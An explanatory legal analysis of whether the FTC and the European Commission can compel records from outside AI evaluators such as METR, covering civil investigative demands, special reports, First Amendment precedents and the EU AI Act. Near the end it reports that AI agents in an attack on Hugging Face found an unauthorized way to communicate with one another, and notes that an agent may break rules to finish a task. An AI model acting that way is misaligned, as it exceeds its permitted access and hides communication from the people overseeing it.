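The FTC can demand an AI evaluator's records without a new licensing law from Congress. Evaluators are outside organizations that test a developer's models or review its safety practices. One of the best known is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. No statute lets an agency routinely examine METR's files, but in September 2026 the FTC said it planned to request information from METR as part of an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic.

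### The investigation

The FTC confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating AI companies over risks to consumers. According to *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026), a spokesperson said the inquiry had begun that summer, and an official said FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson opened it before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The FTC is looking for violations of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices.

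On October 14 the FTC sent civil investigative demands (CIDs) to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The FTC probably wants to compare the marketing materials with the companies' internal records. If a company advertised a model as safe while its own tests showed otherwise, the FTC could call the advertisement deceptive.

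The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, the day the company pitched its stock market listing to investors. An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models. Witnesses under a civil investigative demand testify to the FTC's own staff, not before Congress as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* suggested. In early November, the FTC had taken no formal action against Anthropic or OpenAI, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

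### METR's position

METR probably has much of what the FTC wants to know. In 2026 it assessed risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and it investigated the Hugging Face attack with another group, Redwood Research, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

Press reports disagree about METR's part in the investigation. Constantin describes it as an organization that the FTC plans to ask for information, while *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) lists it among those under investigation. The difference matters to METR because a witness only has to produce documents, while the FTC may eventually sue an organization it is investigating.

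It is not publicly known whether METR had received a demand by December 2026, and METR has made no known response. In mid-October Curi's source said demands to outside AI organizations would come later, and Infobae's November 4 account mentions none to METR. FTC investigations are usually confidential, so METR could have received a demand without a public announcement. A formal objection would be easier to notice because the FTC publishes petitions against its demands.

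### How a demand works

The FTC sends civil investigative demands (CIDs) under section 20 of the FTC Act to investigate unfair or deceptive practices and antitrust violations. A CID can require any combination of documents, written answers and testimony. The commissioners must first pass a resolution authorizing compulsory process for that kind of investigation. According to the FTC, they voted 3 to 0 in 2023 for a ten-year resolution covering AI products and services. The staff could already work under that resolution when the 2026 investigation began.

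A recent dispute shows how the recipient of a civil investigative demand (CID) can object. In January 2026 the FTC sent a CID to the Endocrine Society, a medical association with more than 18,000 members, about its guidelines on treating minors with gender dysphoria. The FTC said it was investigating whether anyone was marketing these treatments with false or unsupported claims. Society representatives met twice with FTC staff, who agreed to limit several requests to documents from 2014 onward.

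The society then petitioned the commissioners to quash the demand. They refused in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, with an opinion by Ferguson. Such petitions rarely look promising, since they go to the same commissioners who oversee the investigation.

A recipient that loses can still refuse to comply. Ferguson acknowledged in his order that a CID is not self-executing, so the recipient faces no penalty until a federal court, at the FTC's request, orders it to comply. But refusing is risky, because Ferguson told MLex (2026) that he would not wait for a company's answers if he already had enough evidence to sue it. That threat should worry a developer more than a nonprofit that is only a witness.

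Section 21 of the FTC Act exempts what a recipient hands over from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. The FTC can, however, give the material to Congress and to other law enforcement agencies that agree to keep it confidential. METR tests models from several competing developers, so handing over one set of its files could give several government offices secrets from all of those developers.

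### Special reports

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order companies to file special reports about their business. The FTC says this power lets it conduct wide-ranging studies without a specific law enforcement purpose. In 2025 the FTC used this power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta, how their chatbots affect children.

On October 28, 2026, the FTC sent orders to nine companies about how they use personal data to set prices and pay. The companies had 45 days to answer and had to confer with FTC staff within 14, according to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*. The FTC criticized an earlier study for covering only "middlemen consultancies" and revealing nothing about actual pricing decisions. By the same logic, if the FTC studied AI testing, it would question the developers first.

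Section 6(b) may also not apply to an evaluator like METR. It covers "persons, partnerships, and corporations", and the FTC Act defines a corporation as an entity that carries on business for its own profit or that of its members. A charity could reasonably argue that it is not covered.

### Why nonprofit status is a weak defense

The same definition limits whom the FTC can sue. METR is funded by donations, and in August it reported that it had raised $71 million in six months. It says it takes no money from the companies whose models it evaluates or from their employees, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. If METR operates as it says, the FTC would have trouble suing it for deception.

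The FTC could still demand METR's documents. The Endocrine Society (2026) argued that an agency that cannot regulate a nonprofit should not be able to investigate one. Ferguson answered that section 20 covers any "legal entity", a broader term than the one that limits the FTC's lawsuits. A nonprofit may have evidence about a company that the FTC can sue. The FTC may also investigate whether an organization really is a nonprofit instead of accepting its claim to be one. Ferguson's reading fits the text and would apply equally to METR.

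An industry body is more exposed to FTC action than METR is. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court held that the FTC could sue a nonprofit association that gave its for-profit members substantial economic benefits. The Frontier Model Forum or the planned Standards Authority might fit that description, depending on what each does for its member developers.

### Relevance and burden

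Judges apply the lenient test from *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) to these demands. In that case, the FTC had ordered salt producers to file reports showing that they were obeying an earlier order. The Supreme Court held that a demand is lawful if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. The Court compared the FTC to a grand jury, which can investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law.

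METR's logs from the Hugging Face attack would easily pass this test in an investigation of AI security incidents. Its list of donors is less obviously relevant, though the FTC might say it needed the list to check whether METR was as independent as it claimed.

A recipient can also object that a demand is too burdensome, but it must show that compliance would unduly disrupt or seriously hinder its operations. The Endocrine Society estimated that its CID would take significant time from at least 30 of its roughly 80 employees and could cost well over $500,000, but Ferguson was not persuaded. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers, so a demand on that scale would take people away from testing models. A judge would be more likely to narrow the demand or allow extra time than to excuse METR from it. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which has criticized the FTC's demands, says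 courts rarely refuse to enforce an agency's subpoena.

### Inspection without a warrant

Two other Supreme Court cases affect what Congress could add to these powers. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search because junkyards were a "closely regulated" industry, whose owners can expect little privacy. Officials can inspect such a business without a warrant if the government has a substantial interest in regulating it, surprise inspections are necessary, and the law limits what inspectors may do.

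*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned a city rule that made hotels show their guest records to any police officer who asked. A hotelkeeper who refused could go to jail for up to six months. The Court struck down the rule by five votes to four because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the officer's demand before they faced punishment. It said it had recognized only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards.

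A civil investigative demand (CID) satisfies *Patel* because the recipient can challenge it before a judge without first risking a penalty. A new law that fined evaluators for refusing to open their files on the spot might not satisfy it. AI evaluation has existed for only a few years and hardly any law governs it, so a court would probably hesitate to add it to the four industries the Supreme Court has recognized as closely regulated.

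Congress could avoid the problem by letting an evaluator challenge a request in court before any fine applied. If the law also required the evaluator to preserve the files in the meantime, delay would matter less. The FRONTIER Act's access rule for licensed auditors is easier to defend legally than a fine, because an auditor that dislikes the terms doesn't have to apply for a license.

### Demands to groups that speak

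Recipients of such demands have had more success with the First Amendment. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court barred Alabama from obtaining the civil rights group's membership lists because members whose names had become public had lost jobs and faced violence. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), it struck down California's requirement that every charity disclose its major donors to the state. The government must show that such a demand serves an important interest and is narrowly tailored to it. METR could use these cases to protect its donors' names, but they would give its test results less protection.

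The recent cases are mostly about retaliation. In November 2023 Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors the press, reported that advertisements on X had appeared next to antisemitic posts. In May 2025 the FTC sent it a civil investigative demand with twenty categories of request, including requests about its editorial methods and its communications about other groups that rate websites. The FTC did not explain what violation it suspected, though the statute requires it to. That August Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand, finding that Media Matters would probably prove "retaliatory animus", according to MediaPost's *FTC Media Matters Probe Likely Violates 1st Amendment, Judge Says*.

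In *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), the D.C. Circuit denied the FTC's request to suspend the district judge's order, with one judge dissenting. The recipient of an FTC demand normally cannot challenge it until the FTC goes to court to enforce it. The judges allowed Media Matters to sue first because the demand was already doing harm. Other groups had stopped communicating with Media Matters, and its staff had held back from reporting on the FTC. In considering the FTC's motive, the court looked at statements by Ferguson before he became chairman and by people he later hired, one of whom had called Media Matters "scum of the earth".

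The court stressed that its ruling was preliminary and that the facts were "presumably unique". According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, the FTC withdrew the demand in April 2026, saying that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter. Media Matters (2026) says it then obtained a binding promise that the FTC would not send it a similar demand.

Bloomberg Government's *Judge Pauses FTC Probe into Transgender Health Provider Groups* (2026) reports that on May 7, 2026, Chief Judge James Boasberg blocked the Federal Trade Commission's demands to the Endocrine Society and the World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH) because both groups were likely to prove retaliation. Erin in the Morning's *Federal Judge Rules Trump Government Has Animus Towards Trans People* quotes him as writing that Congress would not have given an agency "license to run roughshod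 over a party's First Amendment rights".

The American Academy of Pediatrics brought a similar case before a different judge. The FTC withdrew the demand at issue on June 22, a month after the hearing and before any ruling (docket in *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Federal Trade Commission*, Hefter, 2026).

A recipient that defeats a demand may still have to face the FTC in court. The FTC withdrew its CID to WPATH too, but then joined several states in an enforcement suit in Texas. The FTC argued in *Plaintiffs Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) that the Washington injunction had covered only one demand. If the Texas case goes ahead, the FTC can request many of the same documents through discovery, as any party to a lawsuit can.

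The FTC sent a civil investigative demand to NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news outlets, on the same day it sent one to Media Matters. The demand to NewsGuard was part of an investigation of advertising boycotts, according to Ferguson's order refusing the company's petition to quash. At the first stage of the court case, Judge Dabney Friedrich declined to block the demand because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, the company's lawyer told the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. NewsGuard appealed.

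NewsGuard is more like an AI evaluator than the medical societies are, because NewsGuard and AI evaluators both publish judgments about other companies' products. NewsGuard's defeat suggests that METR would need evidence of actual damage, for example that a developer stopped sharing data with it after the demand arrived.

METR would also have to prove a retaliatory motive. Its published research is protected speech, and presidential adviser David Sacks has publicly questioned its links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. But Sacks doesn't run the FTC, and the FTC has a legitimate reason to contact an organization that investigated one of the incidents. On the known facts, a retaliation claim by METR would be much weaker than the one Media Matters brought. It would be stronger if the FTC asked for METR's correspondence with the administration's critics.

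### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has rules on access to AI developers' records, but they contain little about evaluators. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the documentation the Act requires and anything else needed to assess the provider's compliance. A provider is the company that develops a model and puts it on the market.

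Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission test a model if the provider's documents aren't enough, or to investigate EU-wide risks. The Commission can demand access through an API or by other technical means, including to source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can fine a provider that supplies misleading information or refuses access up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2, 2026, as the start date for these fines.

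Both articles place these duties on the provider alone. METR doesn't market a model, so the Commission can't use either article to demand METR's notes. The Commission can get some of METR's work through providers, because their required documentation includes evaluation results and, where relevant, a description of outside adversarial testing.

Suppose METR runs 200 trials on an OpenAI model and sends the company a 30-page report. The Commission can ask OpenAI for the report and any logs OpenAI kept. If METR's researchers wrote a harsher draft but never sent it to OpenAI, the Commission has no right to it under the AI Act.

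For the same reason, the Federal Trade Commission could not demand records from the Standards Authority and would have to ask each member developer for its copies. European competition law does allow the European Commission to demand information from associations of companies and inspect their offices, but only when it is investigating a possible restraint of competition. An agreement to delay releases fits that description better than a badly designed safety test does.

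The Commission could also hire an evaluator as one of its experts under Article 92 and get the test results directly. The Act requires those experts to be independent of AI providers, so an organization whose staff worked inside Anthropic might not qualify.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and El Destape reports that Anthropic proposed a central role for METR. The promises concern what evaluators may see, but the companies are not known to have settled who will keep the evaluators' notes or for how long. A government that wants the notes will have to send its demand to whoever keeps them.

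Suppose a METR evaluator reads an incident log on Anthropic's computers and writes notes about her concerns. If she writes them on METR's laptop, the FTC can demand the log from Anthropic and the notes from METR. If her contract requires everything to stay on Anthropic's systems, METR may have nothing to produce. But FTC demands cover documents under a recipient's "actual or constructive custody or control", so METR might still have to retrieve the notes if the contract gave it a right to them. The FTC could also call the evaluator to testify about what she remembers.

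Keeping all the records at the company would protect its trade secrets, but the company would then control the evidence against it. Evaluators would do better to keep their own notes and a list of the files they read, even if they can't copy the files. An investigator could then tell whether something had gone missing.

METR also has no record-keeping duty like FINRA's. Destroying documents to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime, but an organization that expects no investigation can discard its files at any time. The contracts for embedded evaluators could set a retention period before any government requests the records.

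### Candor and the facts

The case against sending demands to evaluators starts from the fact that METR depends on developers to give it models, computing credits and sometimes internal logs, which no law requires them to provide. A company that expects METR's files to end up at the FTC may share less, or may hire an evaluator through its lawyers in the hope that legal privilege will cover the results.

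The Media Matters case is better evidence than NERC or INPO that a demand can silence people, because Media Matters staff described specific losses under oath and the FTC did not dispute at that stage that the losses had occurred. But the demand on Media Matters was hostile and very broad, and an evaluator that received a short request about one incident might suffer much less.

Developers may also lose less than they fear by sharing logs with METR. The FTC has already demanded incident documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, so withholding a log from METR would not keep it from the government. A demand to METR would also cover its researchers' opinions, drafts and correspondence with the developer, which are the records most likely to make a developer cautious.

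These records may also be the ones the public most needs an investigator to see. Ferguson said in September that reviews of the logs showed AI systems following their instructions and not acting on their own. Business Standard reports that the agents in the Hugging Face attack found an unauthorized way to communicate with one another. Both descriptions could be true, because an agent told to finish a task may break rules to finish it. Judging how far the developer was at fault requires reading the instructions alongside the logs, and METR has already done some of this. Ferguson also helps lead the presidential task force on AI, so an independent record would help check the government's account as well as the companies'.

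The FTC could reasonably get the logs from the developers first and ask METR only for what it alone can supply, including its drafts, the terms of its access, and any changes a developer requested before publication. If OpenAI had asked METR to remove a finding, both organizations should have the email, and the FTC could compare the copies.
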